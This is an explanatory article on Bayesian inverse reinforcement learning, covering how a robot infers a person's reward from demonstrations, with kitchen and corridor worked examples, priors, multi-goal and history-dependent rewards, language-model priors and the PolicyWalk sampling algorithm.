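# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: how a robot infers the aim of a human task and reproduces it

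## Background: rewards, policies and learning a task by watching

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning lets a robot infer what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation to represent the task's aim, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The Bayesian version gives every candidate reward function a probability instead of choosing just one. The robot can then plan its own actions, even in rooms where nobody has shown it the task.

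Some researchers want to know the reward itself, for instance to model how an animal learns or how an opponent plays poker. A robot's designer usually wants the behaviour and uses the reward to produce it.

### A household task as a decision process

In a small example task, a person standing at a kitchen sink carries a washed mug to a drying rack on the far counter. The shorter route goes through a narrow gap beside the island, and the longer one goes past the stove and then the fridge.

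A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a job with five parts. The states are the possible situations, which here are the person with the mug at the sink, in the gap, at the stove, at the fridge or at the rack. The actions are the steps the person can take from each state. The transition probabilities, T(s,a,s′), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function, R(s), is 10 for the state where the mug is in the rack and 0 for every other state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the mug in the rack is worth 10 on arrival, 9 from one step away and 8.1 from two. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

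A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To compare actions, one needs to know how good each is in the long run, and the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), measures this: it is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q*-values obey the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q*(s′,a′)

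The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

We can solve the equation for the kitchen by working backwards from the rack, where the job ends. If every step succeeds, the step from the gap to the rack is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the step from the sink into the gap is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The long way takes one more step, so its first step is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q*-value in each state, so it goes through the gap.

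The same procedure works when steps can fail, though the values change. Suppose the gap is so tight that the step out of it fails one time in five, leaving the person in the gap to try again. Entering the gap is then worth about 7.90, which is still better than 7.29.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

A robot that has watched the person cross the kitchen can use the recording in two ways. It can use behaviour cloning, which fits a mapping from states to actions, and copy what the person did in the current state, interpolating if the recording doesn't include that state. Or it can first infer the reward and then plan actions to maximise it.

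Now someone leaves a chair in the gap. The person in the recording stepped from the sink into the gap, so a robot that copies the recorded action walks into the chair, stays at the sink, and keeps repeating the step. A robot that has inferred a reward for the mug being in the rack, and whose model of the room includes the chair, solves the Bellman equation again. A step towards the gap would now leave it at the sink, so that step is worth 0.9 × 7.29, about 6.56. A step towards the stove is still worth 7.29, so the robot goes that way, although nobody demonstrated that route.

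Moving the rack is a harder test. If the rack is now beside the fridge, the cloned policy still takes the mug through the gap to the bare counter where the rack used to be. A planning robot will do the same if it inferred a reward for being at that spot in the room. It will go to the right place only if the reward is defined in terms of the mug and the rack, and it can't tell which of these rewards is correct from a recording made with the rack in one position.

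Blocked paths are also a problem on real roads. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) discusses an earlier model of travel that learned from GPS traces how likely a traveller was to take each option at each point. Closing one road can change the sensible turns across the whole network, so such a model needs a separate set of probabilities for every destination and every closure, each estimated from very little data. But a driver's dislike of slow roads or hard left turns need not change when a street closes.

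Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that even slight changes to the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, will probably make a learned policy unusable. That seems too strong. In the kitchen, the cloned policy stays optimal unless the step out of the gap fails more than half the time, at which point the long way becomes better. A cloned policy fails when the best action changes or when the robot reaches a state the recording never covered. The robot can reach such a state even if the room stays the same, because a small copying error may carry it off the person's path.

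Inferring the reward can also take fewer demonstrations than copying the expert's actions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. One of the comparison programs repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. The IRL program came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed. However, Abbeel and Ng gave it an exact model of the grid to plan with and described the squares using the same blocks they had used to place the rewards. A robot in a real kitchen would have to obtain both a model and a suitable description of its surroundings, while copying requires neither. If the room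 doesn't change and recordings are plentiful, copying may well be more sensible.

### From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning

Control engineers posed the inverse problem decades before anyone connected it with learning robots. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices that make a given control law optimal, which allowed that there might be many. A control law is a policy, and a performance index serves as the reward function. Kalman gave a full answer for the narrow class of linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. A stable law in that class is optimal for some such cost exactly when the size of its "return difference", one plus the gain around the feedback loop, is at least one at every frequency.

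Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, restated the problem for machine learning. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Two years later came the first algorithms, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander works through the finite case in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Number the actions so that the person's choice in each state is action 1, let P₁ and Pₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action a, and write the rewards of all the states as a vector R. The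 person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists how much each state is worth to someone who keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires that the person's action lead, on average, to a next state at least as good as the one any alternative leads to. Many vectors R satisfy it, so Ng and Russell added rules for choosing among them: prefer a reward under which the person's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and prefer small rewards, zero in most states.

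Abbeel and Ng noticed that a robot may be able to match a person without settling which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether a car has just collided or which lane it is in. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. Suppose the robot finds a policy π̃ whose totals lie within a distance ε of the person's totals, μ_E. Then

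|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for any weights w of length at most one. The robot does about as well as the person by the person's own lights, whatever the weights are.

To test the method, either Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrated styles in all five cases. The weights mostly made sense too. The weight on collisions was −0.0767 for the careful style and +0.2340 for the one that aimed at other cars. However, Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true weights, and its guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations because the totals μ depend on the transition probabilities. If a chair is placed in the gap, the robot may be unable to match the person's old totals and would then need the weights.

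In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treated each of the person's actions as evidence and used it to update a probability distribution over reward functions. Their method doesn't require a complete policy as input or assume that the person never makes mistakes.

Ziebart and colleagues took another way out of the ambiguity a year later, with maximum entropy IRL. Many distributions over paths reproduce the feature totals in a set of demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference between paths beyond what the totals require. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ under that distribution is

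P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ holds the feature totals along the path, θ the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely path covered at least 90% of the driver's route 53.0% of the time. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached 43.1%. The third model, which scores one action at a time by its Q*-value, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, reached 50.4%.

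The gap between 53.0% and 50.4% is small, but Ziebart and colleagues also objected in principle to models that score actions one at a time. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch of road, such a model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. Bayesian IRL in its original form has the same problem as the action-based models, because the probability it gives a route depends partly on where the forks are. Maximum entropy IRL has a different limitation for a robot that needs to estimate its own uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to paths, but the fitting procedure still returns a single set of reward weights.

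### How people read goals from actions

Cognitive scientists were meanwhile developing much the same method to explain how people interpret each other's actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer assumes the other person plans more or less efficiently in an MDP, then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the actions.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused along the way, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the wall was solid, an alien that walked round it could have been heading for goal A or goal B, and the viewers rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they rated B less likely after the same walk,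 because an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut. The inverse planning model's estimates shifted in the same way. An action is therefore evidence about a goal only relative to the other actions available, so IRL needs a model of the environment as well as a recording of the movements.

Baker and colleagues also point to experiments in which infants as young as six months expect a person to keep pursuing the same goal by the most efficient means when the surroundings change. The infants' situation is like the robot's in the example of the chair in the gap. The maze viewers had an easier problem than a robot has, because they chose among three goals marked with letters, while a robot may have to consider every way of assigning numbers to states.

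### Many rewards for one behaviour

With that many candidates, many reward functions will fit the observed behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero in every state. Every action then has a Q*-value of zero and every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits carrying a mug to the rack as well as it fits walking in circles. Ng and Russell's rules exclude it, but many sensible candidates remain. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with only four states, in which the observed policy keeps returning to one state and then moves at random to one of three, including that same state. A high reward in any one of the three would account for the behaviour.

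An algorithm that must return one reward function breaks such ties with a rule about margins or simplicity that is unrelated to what this person wants. Its output looks the same whether the chosen reward function fit the demonstrations far better than the others or only as well as a dozen of them. In the kitchen, such an algorithm might choose a reward for being at the far counter, and the robot would perform perfectly until someone moved the rack. If the algorithm had kept both candidate rewards, each with a probability, it could have computed beforehand that the two favor different places for the mug.

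## From observed actions to a probability for each reward

To compare a reward for the mug being in the rack with one for the mug being at that spot on the counter, a Bayesian robot needs two numbers for each reward. The prior is the probability it gives the reward before seeing any demonstration. The likelihood is the probability that the person would have acted as they did if that reward were the true one. Following Bayes' theorem, the robot multiplies the two numbers for each reward, then rescales the products to add up to one.

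### The probability of one action

If the robot assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip would have probability zero under the true reward, and the robot would rule that reward out for good. Ramachandran and Amir assumed instead that better actions are likelier but that mistakes happen. A Boltzmann-rational person in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,b))

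The Q*-values are for reward R, and the sum is over every action b available in s. Dividing by this sum, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution over the energies of particles has the same form. Machine learning papers usually call the formula a softmax.

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. With two actions, the probability of the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference between their Q*-values. In the kitchen, entering the gap was worth 8.1 and going past the stove 7.29, so Δ is 0.81. A person with β = 1 enters the gap 69% of the time, compared with 98% at β = 5.

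Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on these probabilities as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards. The formula also assumes that people choose actions with these probabilities, which psychologists have reasons to doubt.

### From a recording to a posterior

Suppose the recording D contains k steps, and at step i the person was in state sᵢ and took action aᵢ. The likelihood of the whole recording is the product

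P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The recorded states depend partly on chance, since a step out of the gap may fail. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, write out the transition probabilities as extra factors and show why one can drop them. These probabilities depend on the room, not the reward, so they are the same for every candidate reward.

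The product is valid only if the person's policy is stationary, meaning that the choice in each state doesn't change over time or depend on earlier steps. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and also assume that the person is trying to collect reward, not exploring. A guest in an unfamiliar kitchen violates both assumptions. The guest opens the wrong cupboard, then the right one, and never opens the wrong one again. Under the model, the first choice is a random mistake that could recur at any moment, although it was sensible given what the guest knew. Ten identical trips to the rack also count in the product as ten independent pieces of evidence, even if the person made nine of them out of habit.

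Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the total of P(D | R) P(R) over all the candidate rewards, so two candidates give two terms. When each of a hundred states can have any reward in a continuous range, nobody can compute P(D) exactly. Sampling methods avoid computing it by comparing two rewards at a time using the ratio of their probabilities, in which P(D) cancels.

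If two rewards give the recording the same likelihood, the recording doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If a robot starts with equal probabilities for the rack and the spot on the counter, they will therefore still be equal after a thousand recordings with the rack in the same place.

### A corridor with two possible goals

We can compute everything in a smaller example, a corridor of five cells numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A person starts in cell 3 and can step only left or right. The person wants to reach either cell 1 or cell 5, and the robot gives each goal a prior probability of 0.5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. We set γ to 0.9 and β to 1.

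Here the step that reaches the goal earns the full reward of 10. A step that leaves the person n steps short of the goal is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. If the goal is cell 5, a step right from cell 3 leaves one more step and is worth 9, while a step left leaves three more and is worth 7.29. The softmax turns these values into probabilities.

| Step | Q* if the goal is 5 | Q* if the goal is 1 | Probability if the goal is 5 | Probability if the goal is 1 |
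|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 3 | 9 | 7.29 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Left from cell 3 | 7.29 | 9 | 0.153 | 0.847 |
| Right from cell 4 | 10 | 6.56 | 0.870 | 0.177 |
| Left from cell 4 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.130 | 0.823 |

The person steps right. The posterior probability of goal 5 is

0.5 × 0.847 / (0.5 × 0.847 + 0.5 × 0.153) = 0.847

This posterior serves as the prior for the next step. The person steps right again, from cell 4 to cell 5, and the probability becomes

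0.847 × 0.870 / (0.847 × 0.870 + 0.153 × 0.177) = 0.965

The person is now in cell 5, and the robot still gives cell 1 a probability of 0.035, because someone with β = 1 could have made two mistakes in a row.

If the person had turned back at cell 4 instead, the probability of goal 5 would be 0.466, slightly less than the original 0.5. Turning back one step short of cell 5 is a bigger mistake for someone who wants cell 5 (it loses 1.9) than the first step right is for someone who wants cell 1 (it loses 1.71).

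A larger β makes the robot infer more from the same movement. After the first step right, the probability of goal 5 is only 0.543 with β = 0.1, but 0.9998 with β = 5. The higher value is fine if the person really is that reliable, but if they step right to switch on the light before walking to cell 1, the robot will be almost certain of the wrong goal. Attaching the reward to the goal cell itself, as in the kitchen, would multiply every Q*-value in the corridor by 0.9. This has the same effect as setting β = 0.9, and the probability of goal 5 after the first step would be 0.823.

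Topper and colleagues found that β needed tuning by hand. If it is too low, rewards that fit the recording badly look plausible. If it is too high, two similar rewards can have such different likelihoods that a search gets stuck on one of them. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) instead treated β as another unknown. They gave it a Gamma prior, which allows any positive value, and inferred it together with the reward.

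### The missing normaliser

The 2007 paper doesn't use quite this likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir divide by a quantity Z, which they call a normalising constant, and then leave it out. Their posterior is proportional to

exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) P(R)

where the sum is over the recorded steps. But a normaliser that makes the action probabilities add up to one is itself a sum of terms exp(β Q*), and those depend on the reward. It is constant for one reward and different for the next, so one can't ignore it when comparing them.

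If a task never ends, adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises every Q*-value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. The best action in each state is still the best by the same margin, so the person's actions give no evidence about c. Yet with β = 1, the unnormalised score is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for each recorded action. This factor cancels in the softmax because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.

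Therefore, if the prior is uniform up to some maximum reward, no reward function can score higher than the one that gives every state the maximum. That reward function, like the all-zero one, makes every policy optimal.

Omitting the normaliser also matters in the corridor. The first step right still gives goal 5 a probability of 0.847, because by symmetry the two goals have the same normaliser in cell 3. The second step right gives 0.994 instead of 0.965. Cell 4 is next to cell 5, so the two actions there are worth more on average if the goal is cell 5, and without the normaliser the person's position raises the probability of goal 5 in addition to the evidence from the step itself. If the person turns back at cell 4, that step is worth 8.1 under either goal, so the unnormalised score leaves the probability of goal 5 at 0.847, whereas the softmax lowers it to 0.466.

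Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the unnormalised exponential an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They used the full softmax instead and compared their version with the 2007 method on randomly generated MDPs and mazes, with 100 runs of each kind. The policy planned from their inferred reward did better than the demonstrator in every setting, while the 2007 method on average did not, which they attributed to its restrictive prior. Their version differed from the 2007 method in likelihood, prior and treatment of β, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Their simulated demonstrators also chose actions by a softmax, as the model assumes.

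Later papers have mostly used the full softmax, and *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) even presents it as the 2007 formula. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, with the normaliser, a reward scores well when the person's actions have higher Q*-values than the alternatives, which is a comparison the evidence can support.

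### Choosing a prior

The simplest prior makes all rewards between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely in each state, independently of the other states. Ramachandran and Amir suggest it for a robot that knows nothing about the task, and many later papers use it, including *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). However, this prior still favours some tasks over others. In a room with 100 states, a task with one goal has a reward close to zero in the other 99. Under this prior, the chance that all 99 rewards lie between −0.1Rmax and 0.1Rmax is 0.1⁹⁹. The prior does not rule out such tasks, but it makes them extremely unlikely compared with tasks where every state is strongly good or bad.

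For problems in which most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Gaussian or a Laplace prior centred on zero. The Gaussian density of a reward r is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and the Laplace density to exp(−|r|/σ), where σ sets how large rewards typically are. If all other states have zero reward, the Laplace prior makes a single reward of 10 as probable as ten rewards of 1, because it depends only on the sum of the rewards' sizes. The Gaussian prior depends on the sum of their squares, so with σ = 5 it makes the ten small rewards about six times as probable. A Gaussian prior therefore suits tasks where many things matter a little, such as preferring smooth floor to rough, while a Laplace prior is better for tasks where a few things matter a lot.

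A Gaussian prior is convenient to compute with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) combines it with the assumption that every observed action is optimal. The posterior then has the same shape as the prior, except that it is zero for any reward that would make an observed action worse than an alternative. Finding its peak is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. But the prior's mean has to contain some information about the task. If the mean is zero in every state, the peak is at the all-zero reward, whatever the person did.

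For planning tasks, where the person is heading for one of a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution whose density is high near zero and near Rmax and low in between, so each state is probably either worthless or valuable. However, their distribution is symmetric and gives about one state in five a reward above 90% of the maximum, which is about 20 goals in a room of 100 states. A Beta distribution weighted towards zero would better fit a task with few goals.

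All these priors treat states as unrelated. In the kitchen that is plainly wrong: a reward for the mug being in the rack should be about the same whether the radio is on or off. Ramachandran and Amir handled this with an Ising prior, a formula that physicists use for magnets in which neighbouring atoms tend to align:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum is over pairs of neighbouring states and the second is over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts rewards up or down. In this formula, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

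Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in exactly one fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, whether the door is locked makes no difference once the player is picking up the treasure. The rewards inferred with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true ones than those inferred with a uniform or a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir did not report whether a player acting on the inferred rewards would also collect more treasure.

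Another way to relate states is with a Gaussian process, which makes the rewards of states with similar features vary together. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) used one to learn rewards that no weighted sum of features could express, while also learning which features mattered.

An experiment by Choi and Kim suggests how much a good prior helps. They drew reward weights from a Gaussian, generated ten trajectories of 50 steps on a 24 by 24 grid, and inferred the most probable weights twice, once with the true Gaussian prior and once with a uniform one. With 36 weights to infer, the true prior cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83, but the resulting policies were about equally good, falling short of the best possible value by 0.16 with the true prior and 0.13 with the uniform one. With 576 weights, the true prior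 cut the error from 13.87 to 2.40 and the shortfall from 1.06 to 0.40. The demonstrations determine the parts of the reward that affect what the person does in this room, and the prior fills in the rest, which may start to matter when someone moves the furniture.

### Older methods as special cases

Some tie-breaking rules in earlier IRL methods turn out to be priors. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the person's policy is optimal and the robot knows all of it.

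According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell maximise the gap between the person's actions and the alternatives, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Taking the logarithm of a posterior with a Laplace prior turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum, in which the prior contributes −|R(s)|/σ for each state. Apart from a scaling factor, this is Ng and Russell's penalty with λ in place of 1/σ. A designer who raises λ to get a simpler reward is therefore implicitly assuming that rewards are typically small.

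The other half of the formula matches Ng and Russell's less closely. They add up the gaps in value between actions, while the 2007 posterior adds up only the Q*-values of the chosen actions. Ramachandran and Amir's paper includes no proof, so it is unclear how they reconciled the two.

Choi and Kim extended the idea to five earlier methods by replacing the Q*-values in the likelihood with each method's own measure of fit. Maximum entropy IRL then finds the most probable reward under a uniform prior, as does Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories rather than complete policies. Maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that separates the person's policy from all others, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

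### Several aims in one recording

So far we have assumed that the person has one reward function throughout the task. But someone who carries a mug to the rack and then walks back to the sink for the next one crosses the same floor in both directions, and no single reward function that depends only on position explains both trips well.

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the recording into groups of actions and gave each group a reward that is positive at one state, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else. Within a group, the person chooses actions by the softmax for that subgoal. The method is "nonparametric" in that the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance.

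The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process. The first action starts a group. Each later action joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of actions already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant η. Suppose η = 1 and the robot has assigned seven actions to the rack and three to the sink. Before the robot considers where the next action leads, that action has probability 7/11 of joining the rack group, 3/11 of joining the sink group, and 1/11 of starting a new group. Because larger groups are more likely to gain actions, the prior favours a few subgoals over many. The posterior combines this prior with how well each subgoal explains the actions assigned to it.

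Michini and How tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid. In one test, a simulated demonstrator completed a loop through four subgoals five times. The method found all four subgoals. Three algorithms that look for a single reward, including the one from 2007, never settled on a policy that matched the demonstrations. They could handle the loop only if someone split the recording by hand or made the reward depend on time.

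Michini and How also considered only the states that the demonstrator had visited as possible subgoals. This saves a great deal of computation, but the method can't recognise an aim the person failed to reach. It also ignores the order of the actions, so from the posterior alone a robot could infer that the sink and the rack both matter, but not that the sink comes first. They suggest following the subgoals in the order of the recording.

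The same prior can sort whole demonstrations by person. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) combined Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process mixture, the model behind the restaurant story. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built on that work in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They mixed 20 trajectories from two simulated experts, one drawn to red objects and one to blue, and their program sorted all 20 correctly without being given the number of experts.

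The two experts were easy to tell apart in that test because the randomly generated grid contained no blue objects, so the second expert was in effect only avoiding red ones. With a third expert added, the score for correct sorting fell to 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On another grid with all three colours, the score was 0.48 because the experts' paths overlapped. If two people behave almost alike in a room, a robot can't tell from the recordings that they want different things.

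Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the work among several processors. Eight processors ran 4.79 times as fast as one, but the sorting score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the reward weights, and the program that merged the results wrongly treated slightly different copies as different experts. The researchers propose updating the weights in one place instead.

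### Rewards that depend on history

Suppose the person puts a mug in the rack only after washing it. If the state records where the mug is but not whether it is clean, no reward on states can express this order. A designer could add "clean" to the state, but would have to know beforehand that cleanliness matters.

Topper and colleagues let the robot infer what it has to remember. They represent the reward as a reward machine, which has a few internal states. The machine takes in a label for each event, moves between its states and outputs rewards. A machine for the mug task needs two states. It starts in "unwashed", moves to "washed" when the mug has been under the tap, and gives a reward for reaching the rack only if it is in "washed".

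Combining the room's state with the machine's state gives an ordinary MDP. For each candidate machine, the robot replays the recorded events to find the state the machine would have been in at each step. It then computes Q*-values in the combined MDP and applies the same softmax and theorem as before. The recording must include the history of events before each action, since the room's state alone no longer determines the reward.

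Even small problems have millions of possible machines, and Topper and colleagues found a uniform prior less useful than one that favours simple machines. They gave each transition a prior probability of 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leaving the internal state unchanged, so the probability that it does both is 0.45. They then searched for the most probable machine instead of keeping the whole posterior, because it isn't clear what the average of two machines would be.

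They tried this on three grid tasks. In one, a simulated expert had to bring coffee to an office, where strong coffee earned 2 and weak coffee 1. The expert made mistakes and averaged 1.37 over 100 episodes, while the robot, acting on the machine it had inferred, averaged 2.0. The robot also did better than the expert in the basic coffee task (0.68 against 0.55) and equally well in the third task. These results took between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per task. They also gave the program the number of internal states in the true machine and the possible reward values in advance, which a household robot would not have.

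### Priors from language models

People can often guess the purpose of a task from one demonstration because they know what people usually want. In a kitchen, "put mugs in the rack" is a far more plausible aim than "put mugs 40 centimetres from the wall". None of the priors above contains this knowledge, and since 2025 several groups have tried to get it from language models.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) is the closest work to Bayesian IRL. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, generates short Python programs from one to three demonstrations. Each program encodes the goals, their order and any constraints, and can apply them to a new scene. A motion planner then estimates how likely the demonstration would be if the program were correct. This estimate uses the Boltzmann formula twice, with one β for the choice of plan and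 another for how well the person carried it out.

Suppose the person keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. If the only aim were to get the mug onto the coaster, most efficient paths would tilt it at some point, so an upright path would be unlikely. A program that requires the mug to stay upright makes the same path much more likely, so it scores higher.

On a real robot arm, the system inferred the correct program from a single demonstration for three of four sorting and tidying tasks. Its planned behaviour was right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's likelihood, the language model found no correct programs, and the planned behaviour was right in 10% of new scenes after three demonstrations. In a simpler two-dimensional test, going from one demonstration to three raised success from 30% to 59% with the likelihood, but only from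 19% to 22% without it. The language model's guesses about what people usually want evidently aren't enough unless the system can check them against what this person did.

The language model proposes programs after receiving the demonstrations, and in later rounds it also receives the scores of its earlier proposals, so it doesn't strictly supply a prior, which must be set before the evidence is considered. It affects the answer mainly by determining which programs enter the pool. A program it never proposes has probability zero, and the weights of the proposed programs add up to one even if all of them are wrong. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't a proper sampling method. They also keep only the best program at the end, which discards the uncertainty that a robot could have used to ask a question.

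Other systems use the language model for more of the calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes the possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under them. In *AutoToM* (2025), the model estimates every probability in the calculation. This avoids solving an MDP for each candidate reward, but the likelihood is only as good as the model's estimates of which routes are short and which steps are hard. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for reward code that fits the demonstrations, without computing a posterior.

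A language model's guess can also be badly wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a system that learns from people's preferences, starting from a reward that a language model wrote. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, this was the best of the three starting points tested. On simulated walking tasks, the language model chose the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but combined them so that standing still earned reward. The system then had to unlearn part of that reward before it could make progress.

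Bayesian IRL has the same weakness when the prior gives the true reward a very low probability. If a language model had given cell 5 of the corridor a prior probability of 0.001, observing two steps to the right would raise it only to 0.027, even though the person would already be standing in cell 5.

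## Computing the posterior

In the corridor, the robot solved two planning problems, one for each possible goal. If each of the five kitchen states can have any of ten rewards, there are 100,000 candidate reward functions, and in a room with 100 states there would be 10¹⁰⁰. The likelihood of each candidate depends on its Q*-values, so the robot has to solve the Bellman equation for a candidate before it can check how well that candidate explains the recording.

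Nobody can work through 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, so Bayesian IRL programs usually sample them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling methods, moves from one candidate to another so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. If the rack has a higher reward than the spot on the counter in 700 of 1,000 samples, the robot estimates a probability of about 0.7 that the rack's reward is higher. Sampling cuts the number of candidates to thousands, but the robot must still solve a planning problem for each one.

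This is practical on small grids. Katupilla and Lakshminath's program for sorting recordings by expert applies the Bellman equation 100 times for every likelihood it computes. With 20 recordings on a grid of 100 squares, a full run of 500 rounds took 134 seconds. On larger problems, planning means training a reinforcement learning agent. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this easily takes hours and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. At ten hours per candidate, a thousand samples would take more than a year.

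### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm reduces the planning needed. It moves over a grid of reward functions where neighbours differ by a small amount δ in the reward of one state.

1. Pick a reward function R at random and plan its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a random neighbour R′.
3. Compute the Q-values under R′ for someone who keeps following π.
4. If some action now beats the one π takes in the same state, plan again, starting from π. Otherwise keep π.
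5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′|D)/P(R|D)). Otherwise stay at R and count it again.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 3 takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. Raising one state's reward by δ raises the value of each state by δ times the expected discounted number of visits to the rewarded state when following π from that state. If no action has a higher Q-value than π's choice in any state, π is optimal for R′ too, and the Q-values from step 3 are the Q*-values that the likelihood needs.

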